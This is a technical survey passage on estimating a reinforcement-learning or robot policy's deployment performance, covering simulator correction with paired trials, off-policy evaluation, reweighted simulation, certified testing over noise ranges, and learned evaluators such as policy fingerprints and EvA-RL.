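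SureSim also has a hedged version for evaluators who don't know whether the simulator will help. It uses three quarters of the permitted error for the corrected interval and one quarter for an interval from the real trials alone, then combines the two. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) adds simulated results to a confidence sequence, which lets the evaluator stop the real trials as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

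### What the correction assumes

The correction removes the simulator's average bias only for the kinds of scenario that the paired trials represent. Suppose a driving simulator overstates the success rate by 0.05 by day and by 0.25 at night, and 40% of deployment trips are at night. The simulator then overstates the overall success rate by 0.13. If the evaluator runs all the paired trials by day, the correction subtracts only 0.05 and the estimate remains 0.08 too high. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that developers tend to collect data in interesting or dangerous scenarios, and suggest treating this as a form of importance sampling.

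The paired and simulation-only runs must also use the same simulator in the same way. An imprecise copy of a real scenario lowers the correlation but causes no bias, as long as the other simulations are equally imprecise. If the evaluator adjusts the camera and lighting for the 20 pairs but leaves the default settings for the 2,000 other runs, the correction measures the simulator's error under one set of settings and applies it to results from another.

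SureSim's own experiment has a similar weakness, because the paired objects came from the laboratory and the others from a library. In the test of $\pi_0$ with four start positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 for the laboratory objects and 0.77 for the library objects. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, although the average real score was 0.83. This adjustment is right if the library objects represent what the robot will handle, but if they are just harder to grasp in the simulator, it is a bias that the confidence interval does not cover. Badithela and colleagues say that they assume both sets come from the same distribution, and that meeting this assumption would require much larger collections of real objects with matching 3D models.

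For the same reason, the evaluator should not adjust the simulator to fit the pairs and then use those pairs for the correction. The differences would be smaller in the paired scenarios than elsewhere, so the estimate would keep part of the simulator's bias.

Both SureSim and Sim2Val estimate a mean, which may not be what the evaluator needs. For the earlier policy that fails once in 1,000 deployment runs but only once in 10,000 simulated ones, 20 paired trials will usually contain no deployment failure. The correction is then almost always zero, and the estimated failure rate stays at about a tenth of the true rate. When the pairs do include a deployment failure, there is usually only one, and it raises the estimate to about 5%. Luo and colleagues list measures of the worst outcomes as future work.

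Snyder and colleagues point out that these methods do not address comparisons between policies either. The correction applies only to the policy tested in the paired trials, so the evaluator needs new pairs for each candidate and each update. Results from earlier versions can help train a predictor or set the coefficient, but they can't replace deployment trials of the current version.

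## Estimating deployment performance when the policy cannot be tried there

Correcting a simulator with paired trials requires the policy to run in deployment at least a few times. A hospital may forbid this for a new insulin-dosing policy until there is evidence that it is safe. The evaluator can instead use logs from an older controller, reweight simulated rollouts to match deployment, or test the policy in a range of simulated environments and report the worst result. Each of these methods still requires some knowledge of the deployment environment.

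### Reweighting an older controller's logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value from data that another policy collected. Suppose a robot arm picks up objects by either pinching or scooping them. The older policy pinches 80% of the time, and the new one would pinch only 20% of the time. In 100 logged runs, 40 of 80 pinches and 18 of 20 scoops succeeded. The new policy is a quarter as likely to pinch and four times as likely to scoop, so the evaluator gives each pinch a weight of 0.25 and each scoop a weight of 4. The new policy's estimated success rate is

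$$\frac{40 \times 0.25 + 18 \times 4}{100} = 0.82 .$$

The estimate depends mainly on the 20 scoops, so its standard error is about 0.15, compared with 0.04 for 100 runs of the new policy itself.

In a rollout with many decisions, the weights multiply. Let $\mu(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the older policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ the same probability for the new policy. The weight after step $t$ is

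$$w_{0:t} = \prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\mu(a_k \mid s_k)} .$$

The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so its transition probabilities cancel and the evaluator doesn't need to know them. *Trajectory importance sampling* multiplies each logged return by the weight of the whole rollout and averages the results. *Per-decision importance sampling* weights each reward only by the decisions up to that point, because later actions cannot affect it:

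$$\hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, w^{(i)}_{0:t}\, r^{(i)}_t .$$

Both estimates are correct on average if the older policy had some chance of choosing every action the new one might choose. Many industrial controllers always choose the same action in a given state, so their logs contain no alternatives to reweight.

The weights can become very large in long rollouts. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the older policy to choose each logged action, the weight after 100 steps is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. In a log of 1,000 rollouts, a single success with that weight would add 13.8 to an estimated success rate that should not exceed 1.

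Most of the importance weights may be close to zero. Suppose the new policy always makes the same choice in a given state, and the older one makes that choice 90% of the time. About one 100-step rollout in 37,600 then matches the new policy throughout. That rollout gets a weight of about 37,600, and all the others get zero. Per-decision weighting helps if rewards arrive early, but makes no difference if the only reward is for success at the end. *Marginalized Off Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* describes the variance of importance sampling as often too high for the estimates to be useful, especially over long horizons.

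Checking the weights can reveal an unreliable estimate. They should average about 1, and the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is roughly the number of equally weighted rollouts that would be as informative as the log. The 100 picking runs have an effective sample size of 31.

One cannot tell from the weights whether the log omits something that influenced the older decisions. For example, nurses may have given less insulin to patients who looked unwell. If the log doesn't record how the patients looked, low doses will seem more harmful than they are. The estimate will also be wrong if the patients or equipment have changed since the log was made.

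### Predicting returns from the log

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids the long products of weights by training a network to predict returns. The network's output $Q(s,a)$ estimates the expected return if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the new policy. The evaluator starts with $Q_0 = 0$ and calculates a target for every logged step, using the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$:

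$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_k(s', a') .$$

Training the network on these targets gives $Q_{k+1}$, which the evaluator uses to calculate the next targets. After one round the network predicts the next reward, after two rounds the next two rewards, and so on. When the predictions cover the whole horizon, the evaluator averages them over the start states and the new policy's actions to estimate that policy's value.

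This method usually has lower variance than importance sampling and doesn't need the older policy's action probabilities. But the network also predicts returns for actions that are rare or absent in the log, and errors in those predictions spread to earlier states in later rounds. Pavse and Hanna (2023), in *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction*, warn that off-policy estimates may be poor if the new policy's states and actions differ greatly from the logged ones. Signs of this problem include predicted returns outside the possible range and estimates that change when the evaluator trains a different kind of network on the same log.

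The *doubly robust estimator*, which *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) credits to Jiang and Li, uses the weighted log to correct the network's predictions. The evaluator works backwards from the last step of each rollout:

$$\hat V_t = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\, Q(s_t, a) + \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - Q(s_t, a_t)\Big).$$

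In the picking example, suppose the network predicts success rates of 0.5 for pinching and 0.8 for scooping, which gives an estimate of 0.74 for the new policy. The predictions are right for the pinches, but the 20 scoops had 18 successes instead of the predicted 16. With a weight of 4, those two extra successes raise the estimate by $4 \times 2/100 = 0.08$, to 0.82. The standard error is 0.06 instead of 0.15, because the large weights now apply only to the network's errors.

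The network has the same role here as the simulator in the control-variate method. If the evaluator trains the network on separate rollouts, the estimate is correct on average as long as either the network's predictions or the probability ratios are correct. The estimate is still very noisy when the network is poor and the horizon is long, because the ratios multiply from step to step.

### Lower bounds for policies trained on logs

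An evaluator deciding whether to release a policy may want a lower bound on its value. Hoeffding's inequality gives one, but the gap between the bound and the estimate is proportional to the largest possible weighted return. If weights can reach 13,800, a 95% lower bound within 0.1 of the estimated success rate would take about 28 billion logged rollouts.

In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022) use an approximate bound instead. They split the log into a training set, from which the policy learns, and a test set for estimating its value. They calculate the bound by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many new samples from the test set with replacement and computing an estimate from each. The 5th percentile of these estimates, for instance, is an approximate 95% lower bound. The developer can repeat this as training progresses and release the policy once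 the bound is high enough.

Bootstrapping can reuse only the rollouts in the test set. In the example where one rollout in 37,600 has all the weight, a test set of 1,000 rollouts would contain no such rollout 97% of the time, and every bootstrap estimate would then be zero. A lower bound of zero is safe but useless if a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, but it is a perfect score if a success counts as 0 and a failure as −1. Evaluators who use this method should therefore avoid negative rewards or add a constant to make them all positive.

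### Collecting better logs safely

If existing logs are not informative enough, the evaluator can run a different policy in deployment just to collect data. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, design such a policy from existing logs. Their method, SCOPE, works backwards from the last step and finds the action probabilities that minimise the variance of the per-decision estimate. Without a safety limit, the best probabilities are proportional to

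$$\pi(a \mid s)\sqrt{m(s,a)},$$

where $m(s,a)$ is the mean square of the weighted return after action $a$. This is the square-root rule that Uesato and colleagues derived for choosing scenarios. SCOPE adds the condition that the expected cost of running the data-collecting policy, such as damage to equipment, must not exceed $1+\varepsilon$ times that of the policy under test.

Chen and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to zero and tested SCOPE on five simulated robots. It was as accurate as running the tested policy directly, with 25% to 58% lower total cost. In a grid world, an earlier method without the safety limit had slightly lower variance, but its cost per rollout was about 60% higher than that of direct testing, while SCOPE's was about 15% lower.

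The safety limit allows the data-collecting policy to be as dangerous as the new policy, so it isn't strict enough if the new policy is too dangerous to run. Chen and colleagues mention that a fixed limit is possible, though it may rule out every policy. They prove that the original limit holds when the costs and returns are known exactly, but in practice SCOPE estimates them from the existing logs. If those logs are very small, Chen and colleagues recommend testing the new policy directly, but that is not an option here.

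### Reweighting simulated rollouts

An evaluator with a simulator can run the new policy there and reweight the rollouts to correct for the simulator's wrong dynamics. Suppose an object slips in 5% of simulated rollouts but would slip in 10% of deployment rollouts. The robot succeeds 20% of the time after a slip and 95% of the time otherwise, so its simulated success rate is 0.91. If the evaluator gives each rollout with a slip a weight of $0.10/0.05 = 2$ and each other rollout a weight of $0.90/0.95 = 0.95$, the weighted success rate is 0.875, the success rate in deployment. If the object never slips in simulation, reweighting cannot make this correction because there are no rollouts with a slip to reweight.

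Katdare, Liu and Driggs-Campbell (2021), in *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization*, estimate these ratios from data. They collect transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, from both the simulator and deployment. They then train a network $g$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_D[\ln g(x)] - \mathbb{E}_A[g(x)] .$$

If $p_D(x)$ and $p_A(x)$ are the probabilities of $x$ in the two datasets, the maximum is where $p_D(x)/g(x) - p_A(x) = 0$, so $g(x) = p_D(x)/p_A(x)$. The evaluator trains one network on whole transitions and another on states and actions only. Dividing the first network's output by the second's removes differences in how often the two datasets contain each state and action, and leaves the ratio of the transition probabilities. The evaluator multiplies these ratios along each simulated rollout and weights the rewards by the product.

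The products can grow very large here too. Katdare and colleagues derive an error bound that grows exponentially with the horizon, so they keep their rollouts to about 100 steps. The error in the estimated ratios falls with the fourth root of the number of transitions, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

The paper tested the method on a real robot arm with a simple controller that moved it to five goal positions. The average return was −0.911 on the real arm and −1.181 in the simulator, a difference of about 30%. Reweighting changed the simulator's estimate to −1.095, reducing the difference to about 20%. In a simulated grid world, the learned ratios gave better estimates than the true ones. The paper suggests that this may be because the network doesn't have to produce valid ratios, so the improvement probably came from errors that happened to cancel.

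A later method, from *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation* (Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell, 2023), replaces the product of ratios with a single ratio for each state and action. This ratio is the share of time the new policy spends there in deployment divided by the share it spends there in the simulator. If a gripper spends 4% of its time near the table's edge in deployment but only 2% in the simulator, those moments get a weight of 2. This avoids the exponential growth, but the deployment share is unknown because the policy has never run in deployment.

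The method infers it from a balance condition. If $d_D$ is the share of time, discounted by $\gamma$, that the policy spends in each situation in deployment, and $d_0$ is the distribution of start states, then

$$d_D(s') = (1-\gamma)\, d_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} d_D(s,a)\, P_D(s' \mid s, a) .$$

The evaluator doesn't know the transition probabilities $P_D$ but has a log of transitions from another controller. The method first weights this log so that each state and action appears as often as in the new policy's simulated rollouts. It then searches for the ratios between deployment and simulation that best satisfy the balance condition on the weighted log. Finally, it weights the simulated rewards by these ratios.

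In four tests where a second, altered simulator stood in for reality, this method reduced the uncorrected simulator's mean squared error by factors of about 26 to 40,000. On a real robot arm, the factor was only 2.6, possibly because the altered simulators differed from the originals in only a few settings, such as gravity or link length, while a real arm differs in many ways. Three methods that used only the logs had about three times the uncorrected simulator's error on the real arm, so adding a simulator clearly helped there.

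Both methods still need transitions from deployment. The log can come from any controller, even one with unknown action probabilities, but it has to include the states and actions that the new policy reaches in the simulator. A controller that sometimes makes mistakes may therefore produce a more useful log than an expert that stays within a narrow range of states. Ratios that don't average about 1 over the simulated data are a sign of failure. The evaluator can also use the method to estimate the performance of the controller that produced the log, then compare the estimate with the logged performance. A large error is a reason to distrust the estimate for the new policy.

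### Testing over a range of environments

An evaluator can test the policy in many versions of the simulator and report the worst result, instead of estimating what deployment is like. If deployment matches one of these versions, the worst result is a lower bound on the deployment value, apart from errors due to chance. The true value may be much higher.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a test for buyers who can't inspect a vendor's policy but can send it observations and receive actions. A rollout counts as a failure if the policy exceeds a safety limit or doesn't complete its task. Counting both matters because one policy for a simulated four-legged robot failed its task in only 1.5% of rollouts but exceeded the safety limit in 99.8%.

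GS and colleagues add noise to the policy's observations and actions at three levels each, which gives nine settings. They run 10,000 simulated rollouts in each setting and calculate a Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the failure rate. To be 90% confident that all nine limits hold simultaneously, they divide the permitted error of 10% equally among them. They certify the policy for a setting if its upper limit there is at most 5%.

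The table shows the results for the most reliable of four policies that drove a simulated car, with random noise from a normal distribution.

| Observation noise | Action noise | Failures | Upper limit | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.6% | 5.1% | no |
| 0 | 0.05 | 4.4% | 4.9% | yes |
| 0 | 0.10 | 4.4% | 4.8% | yes |
| 0.05 | 0 | 74.1% | 75.1% | no |
| 0.10 | 0 | 83.4% | 84.2% | no |

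The policy is certified with action noise but not without it. This is probably due to chance, since the standard error of each failure rate is about 0.2 percentage points and the policy is close to the limit in all three settings without observation noise. Observation noise has a much larger effect, which is a real weakness of the policy. The test didn't include any observation noise levels between 0 and 0.05, so a buyer whose sensor has a noise level of 0.01 can't tell whether the policy would fail 5% or 50% of the time.

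The type of noise matters as well as its level. Uniform observation noise of 0.05 caused failures in 56% of rollouts instead of 74%. Deliberately chosen disturbances of up to 0.06 barely changed the failure rate, although one would expect an attack to do more damage than random noise. GS and colleagues scale the random noise to the range of each measurement, and the attack may use a different scale. A certificate is therefore useful only if the buyer can convert its noise levels to those of a real sensor.

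The worst result is also not always at the edge of the range. For another of the four policies, delaying every action by five steps reduced the failure rate from 19.5% to 12.4%, so a tester who tried only the longest delay would have missed the worst case.

The method's lower bounds on reward are much less useful. The most reliable policy has a mean reward of 23, but its lower bound is −277, because the margin in Hoeffding's inequality is proportional to the range of possible rewards, here about 20,000. Reducing that margin from 300 to 10 would take 9 million rollouts per setting.

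All these limits apply only to the simulated settings, and GS and colleagues say that the method still needs a test in a real deployment. A certificate for sensor noise does not cover the result if the real camera fogs up or the floor is wet. Including more conditions quickly increases the number of rollouts needed. Ten conditions at three levels each give 59,049 combinations, which would take about 590 million rollouts at 10,000 per combination. Adding more extreme conditions also lowers the worst result, until every policy fails.

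### Measuring how wide the range must be

The range can come from measurements instead of guesswork. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured the gap between a simple motion model and two kinds of real robot, one small and wheeled and the other four-legged. They sent each robot to a random position, gave it a random command and compared its movement with the model's prediction. They used the largest prediction error as the allowance for the gap.

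With 600 random measurements for the wheeled robot, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of such errors are within the allowance. With 100 measurements for the four-legged robot, it gives the same confidence that at least 97% are.

Akella and colleagues then added a random disturbance, up to the size of the allowance, to every simulated step. They adjusted each controller until its simulated runs showed, with 95% confidence, that it would avoid obstacles at least 99% of the time. After that, they ran the controllers on the real robots. All 40 runs with the wheeled robots and all 10 with the four-legged robot succeeded, which is compatible with failure rates of up to 7.2% and 26%, respectively.

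The guarantee for the gap covers a single step. If 0.5% of steps exceed the allowance independently, 63% of 200-step runs contain at least one that does. The guarantee also applies only to the random positions and commands used for the measurements, and a controller may spend most of its time in situations where the model is less accurate. A controller can also pass the simulated test and still fail under a steady error of a permitted size, because the test's random disturbances partly cancel. A hundred one-centimetre pushes in random directions typically move a robot about 10 centimetres, but a wheel that always pulls to the left could move it a full metre.

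In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) let the allowance depend on the robot's state and command, so it can be small in slow, straight motion and larger in fast turns. They also account for randomness in a command's effect. In their demonstration, a controller designed with an earlier method that ignored this randomness hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs. Their bound applies to the average next state, so a single noisy step can still fall outside it. They measure the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator that they assume is close to reality, so the gap between that simulator and a real robot remains unknown.

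### What the evaluator must know about deployment

| Method | Information about deployment | Result | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older controller's logs | States, actions and rewards, including the actions the new policy would choose; action probabilities for importance sampling | Estimate or approximate lower bound | A few rollouts have most of the weight; different networks disagree |
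| Reweighted simulation | Transitions that cover the new policy's simulated behaviour | Estimate | Ratios do not average 1; the older controller's performance comes out wrong |
| Assumed range of environments | Limits on how deployment can differ from the simulator | Lower bound if the limits are right | Deployment measurements fall outside the range |
| Measured range | Random test movements on the real system | Approximate lower bound | New measurements exceed the allowance |

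Without any of this information, an evaluator cannot estimate the representativeness gap, because the simulated results would be the same whatever the deployment value is. If that value could be either 0.90 or 0.50, an estimate of 0.70 is off by 0.20 in either case, and any other estimate could be off by more. In general, the largest possible error is at least half the difference between the highest and lowest deployment values the evaluator cannot rule out.

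## Predicting deployment value with a learned evaluator

If engineers have records of how each of many earlier policies behaved in a short test and performed in deployment, they can train a network, called a *learned evaluator*, to predict deployment performance from test behaviour. They can then evaluate a new policy with just the short test, but the prediction is reliable only if the test is as informative about this policy's deployment performance as it was for the earlier ones.

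### Fingerprinting a policy

In *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020), Harb, Schaul and colleagues trained a network to predict a policy's expected return from the policy itself. The policy's weights are the obvious input, but very different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, 30 units in a hidden layer can be reordered in about $10^{32}$ ways without changing any output. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022), which later used the same method, gives these symmetries as a reason to evaluate a policy from its actions instead.

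Harb and colleagues feed the policy a fixed set of *probing states* and record how it would act in each. The list of these actions is the policy's *fingerprint*. One of their tasks is to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. With 20 probing states and a probability for each of the two pushes, the fingerprint has 40 numbers, however large the policy network is. The probing states begin as random noise and don't have to be possible in the environment. Training adjusts them together with the evaluator's weights, so that the fingerprint becomes more informative about the policy's return.

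Taking a fingerprint requires no rollouts, but training the evaluator requires a great many. For the cart task, Harb and colleagues created 1,000 random policies and ran each for 100 episodes. They divided the range of returns into 41 equal intervals and trained the evaluator to predict the probability $p_b$ that a return falls in interval $b$. With $m_b$ as the midpoint of the interval, the predicted expected return is

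$$\hat J = \sum_{b=1}^{41} p_b\, m_b .$$

Harb and colleagues aimed to improve policies. They removed every policy with an average return above 30, out of a possible 100, from the training data, and then adjusted the weights of new policies to raise the predicted return. The new policies came close to the maximum when the evaluator used fingerprints as input, but the method failed for policies with a hidden layer when it used raw weights. In a second task, a simulated swimming worm, the evaluator learned from a million rollouts, 500 for each of 2,000 policies. All five policies that they improved with it beat the benchmark scores of three standard training algorithms.

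These results show that the evaluator could identify changes that would improve a policy. They are weaker evidence that its predictions are accurate, because an evaluator that overstates every return by 20 points would lead to the same changes. Harb and colleagues describe the estimate as having low variance but some bias. A policy's fingerprint is the same every time, so repeating the test can't reduce the error. They also warn that improving a policy this way can produce one unlike any in the training data, and suggest checking its real performance from time to time.

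### How few probing states are enough

Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, trained the evaluator and the policy in turn. They compare the evaluator to a teacher who learns both which questions to ask and how to mark the answers. After each episode, the program stores the policy and its return $G$, then adjusts the probing states $\tilde s_1, \dots, \tilde s_K$ and the evaluator's other weights $\phi$ to minimise

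$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(V_\phi\big(\pi(\tilde s_1), \dots, \pi(\tilde s_K)\big) - G\big)^2\Big].$$

The program then changes the policy's answers in the direction that raises the predicted return. When Faccio and colleagues applied the method to a network that recognises handwritten digits, some of the probing states gradually turned from noise into digits. The network reached 82.5% accuracy with 10 probing states and 87% with 50.

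The robot tasks used 200 probing states by default, but some needed far fewer. With only five, the method trained good policies for the swimming worm and for a one-legged hopping robot. A two-legged walking robot needed at least 50 to reach a return above 2,000.

In another experiment, Faccio and colleagues took three probing states from the swimming task and recorded the action a near-optimal policy took in each. They then trained a new network to produce the same three actions. The new network earned a return of 355, compared with 364 for the original policy. For the hopping robot, matching the actions in five states was enough for a return of 2,200.

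Three probing states are not enough to evaluate every swimming policy. The new network did well because its actions varied smoothly between the three states. Another network could choose the same actions in those states and act badly everywhere else, and an evaluator given only those actions would have to predict the same return for both. Faccio and colleagues acknowledge that different policies may need different probing states.

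Some evidence suggests that an evaluator can handle kinds of policy it wasn't trained on. In one task, an evaluator trained only on policies with hidden layers guided the training of a linear policy, which has none. The linear policy reached a return of 345, compared with 360 for the best policy in the evaluator's training data. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) also extends fingerprinting to networks that rate each possible action instead of choosing one.

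A fingerprint describes only the policy. If the real floor becomes more slippery, the policy still produces the same outputs for the same probe inputs, so the prediction does not change.

### Evaluation-aware reinforcement learning

Deshmukh and colleagues use short rollouts instead of single answers and also train the policy to be easier to evaluate. They call their method *evaluation-aware reinforcement learning* (EvA-RL), and they call judging a policy from a few rollouts *low-shot policy evaluation*.

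The assessment runs the policy briefly from each of $k$ fixed start states, $s_A^1, \dots, s_A^k$, and records the returns $G_A^1, \dots, G_A^k$. The learned evaluator is a transformer, a network that can relate every item in a list to every other. It takes the $k$ start states, the $k$ returns and a deployment start state $s_D$ as inputs, which makes only 11 inputs when $k = 5$. It outputs $\hat V(s_D; \Xi)$, the predicted deployment value from $s_D$, where $\Xi$ stands for the assessment results. Averaging the predictions over many deployment start states gives an estimate of $J_D$ with no further rollouts.

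For their theoretical analysis, Deshmukh and colleagues use a simpler evaluator, which averages the assessment returns according to how similar each start state is to $s_D$:

$$\hat V(s_D; \Xi) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(s_D, s_A^i)\, G_A^i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(s_D, s_A^i)} .$$

Suppose a robot scores 0.9 with an upright cup and 0.5 with a fallen one. If a tilted cup has a similarity of 3 to the upright cup and 1 to the fallen one, its predicted score is $(3 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.5)/4 = 0.80$. This is too low if the robot handles tilted cups 95% of the time.

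An ordinary training method would leave the robot as it is and try to improve the evaluator. EvA-RL also changes the policy, by choosing it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_D}\Big[V_D(s_D) - \beta\,\big(V_D(s_D) - \hat V(s_D; \Xi)\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is the deployment value, and the second is a penalty for evaluation error, weighted by $\beta$. The robot can reduce the penalty by improving with upright or fallen cups, which raises the prediction for tilted ones, or by getting worse with tilted cups. Getting worse increases the objective only when $\beta$ exceeds 3.3, because the objective for a tilted cup changes at the rate $1 - 2\beta(0.95 - 0.80)$ as its value rises.

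A policy can be both high-performing and predictable. If a robot succeeds 90% of the time with every cup, any weighted average of its success rates predicts exactly 0.90. The two goals conflict when a policy can't do equally well everywhere and its strengths don't follow the pattern the evaluator learned.

### Training the policy and evaluator in turn

The evaluator is untrained at the start, so a penalty based on its predictions would change the policy arbitrarily. EvA-RL therefore begins with a warm-up that trains the policy on its deployment return alone. The program saves the assessment returns of each version of the policy, along with deployment start states and the returns $G_D$ from them.

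Once there is enough data, two updates alternate. The first trains the evaluator's weights $\phi$ on the saved results, which come from many versions of the policy:

$$\phi \leftarrow \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(G_D - \hat V_\phi(s_D; \Xi)\big)^2\Big].$$

The second runs the current policy in both environments and adjusts its weights $\theta$, with the evaluator held fixed:

$$\theta \leftarrow \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[G_D - \beta\,\big(G_D - \hat V_\phi(s_D; \Xi)\big)^2\Big].$$

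In practice, each update takes only a few steps toward the optimum. The policy update changes behaviour in both environments. It raises or lowers the deployment return, and it shifts the assessment returns in whichever direction brings the prediction closer to the deployment return.

The objective also discourages returns far above the prediction. Its derivative with respect to $G_D$ is $1 - 2\beta(G_D - \hat V)$, which is negative when the return exceeds the prediction by more than $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the larger value in the arcade-game experiments, this threshold is 5 points. With $\beta = 0.01$ it is 50 points, and with 0.0005, a value from the robot experiments, it is 1,000. The right $\beta$ therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten without dividing $\beta$ by ten would make the penalty ten times as large relative to the return.

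### Why a larger penalty cannot raise the return

Suppose the evaluator is fixed, so that every policy $\pi$ has a definite deployment value $J(\pi)$ and a definite mean squared evaluation error $E(\pi)$. Take two penalty coefficients with $0 \le \beta_1 < \beta_2$, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the best policies under each. Since $\pi_1$ is best under $\beta_1$ and $\pi_2$ is best under $\beta_2$,

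$$J(\pi_1) - \beta_1 E(\pi_1) \ge J(\pi_2) - \beta_1 E(\pi_2),$$

$$J(\pi_2) - \beta_2 E(\pi_2) \ge J(\pi_1) - \beta_2 E(\pi_1).$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the values and leaves

$$(\beta_2 - \beta_1)\big(E(\pi_1) - E(\pi_2)\big) \ge 0,$$

so $E(\pi_2) \le E(\pi_1)$. The larger coefficient cannot increase the evaluation error. Rearranging the first inequality then gives

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \ge \beta_1\big(E(\pi_1) - E(\pi_2)\big) \ge 0,$$

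so it cannot increase the return either.

For example, suppose one policy has a value of 0.90 and a squared error of 0.04, and another has a value of 0.85 and a squared error of 0.01. The first is better if $0.90 - 0.04\beta > 0.85 - 0.01\beta$, or $\beta < 1.67$. For larger $\beta$, training favors the second policy, whose return is 0.05 lower but whose evaluation is more accurate.

Deshmukh and colleagues checked the result in 1,000 random environments with five states each, using two of the states as the assessment. On average, both the error and the return fell as $\beta$ rose. The proof assumes that training finds the best policy, which is realistic with five states but not with a large network. It also requires the same evaluator for both coefficients. If the evaluator learns alongside the policy, each value of $\beta$ leads to a different evaluator, and a larger $\beta$ could in principle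 end with a higher return.

### Sampled returns also penalise variance

The objective refers to the deployment value $V_D(s_D)$, which nobody can observe directly. The policy update uses the return $G_D$ of a sampled rollout instead, and this changes what the penalty measures. For a given start state, write the error as

$$G_D - \hat V = (G_D - V_D) + (V_D - \hat V).$$

The first bracket is the luck of the deployment rollout and is zero on average. The assessment rollouts are separate, so this luck is independent of the prediction and the cross term vanishes when both sides are squared. What remains is

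$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G_D - \hat V)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(G_D) + \mathbb{E}\big[(V_D - \hat V)^2\big].$$

The penalty therefore includes the variance of the return, even if the evaluator is perfect. Suppose one policy always earns 50 points, and another earns 0 or 110 with equal probability, for an average of 55. The second policy's return has a variance of 3,025, so with $\beta = 0.01$ its score is $55 - 30.25 = 24.75$. The first policy's return has no variance, so its score is 50. Training therefore selects the first policy, although it earns less on average and the evaluator predicts both averages exactly.

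The evaluator's own training doesn't have this problem, because the variance of the return is the same whatever the evaluator predicts. A preference for steady returns may be welcome in a policy that controls a medical device, and it also makes direct testing more precise. But a user who sees a smaller penalty can't tell whether the predictions have improved or the policy has become more cautious. Two independent deployment rollouts from the same start state would distinguish these cases, because the expected value of $(G_1 - \hat V)(G_2 - \hat V)$ is $\mathbb{E}[(V_D - \hat V)^2]$. This requires twice as many deployment rollouts.

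### What the experiments found

All the experiments took place in simulation, with one simulated setting standing in for deployment. The assessment ran from five start states, for 10 steps each in three simple arcade games and 25 steps each in three robot tasks: a running robot (HalfCheetah), an arm that reaches for a target (Reacher) and a four-legged robot (Ant). For comparison, Deshmukh and colleagues used the standard off-policy methods: fitted Q-evaluation, importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator.

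In the arcade games, they first trained an evaluator on the policies from an ordinary training run, froze it, and then trained new policies with the penalty. Larger values of $\beta$ gave lower evaluation errors and lower returns, as expected from the proof. When the evaluator kept learning slowly, the returns recovered and the error stayed low. An evaluator trained from scratch alongside the policy was also more accurate than the off-policy methods on the same policies with the same amount of data.

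Results on the robot tasks were less consistent. The table shows the mean absolute error of the predicted values, and the baseline is the best off-policy method in each task. The January 2026 version of the paper averages over 20 training runs with different random seeds, while an earlier version used five. The figures after "±" are standard errors.

| Task | EvA-RL, 20 seeds | Best baseline, 20 seeds | EvA-RL, 5 seeds | Best baseline, 5 seeds |
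|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4.18 | 5.28 | 3.46 ± 0.94 | 3.31 ± 1.61 |
| Reacher | 13.90 | 35.30 | 13.02 ± 0.65 | 32.33 ± 5.95 |
| Ant | 16.47 | 15.80 | 2.85 ± 0.57 | 10.65 ± 4.51 |

EvA-RL has a clear advantage in both versions only on Reacher, where its error is about 60% below the baseline's. Between versions, it went from slightly behind to 21% ahead on HalfCheetah, and from far ahead to slightly behind on Ant, where its error rose almost sixfold. Other settings may have changed too, but results that vary this much are weak evidence for a general advantage. The comparison is somewhat hard on EvA-RL, because the best baseline is not always the same method and a user would have to choose one without knowing which would win.

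In most of the experiments, the assessment and deployment environments had the same dynamics and rewards but differed in start states, rollout length and discounting. The evaluator therefore had to learn how the first 10 or 25 steps relate to a whole episode. This is useful, but these experiments don't test whether the evaluator can correct for errors in a simulator's physics.

In the one test with different dynamics, EvA-RL's error was 1.65, compared with 1.97 for the baseline. Its average return was −4.78, compared with −4.61 for ordinary training. If the errors and returns are on the same scale, EvA-RL reduced the error by 0.32 but lowered the return by 0.17, and the remaining error was still about a third of the size of the return. This test shows that the method can work when the physics differs, but not how much the physics can differ before it fails.

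### Where the evaluator's accuracy comes from

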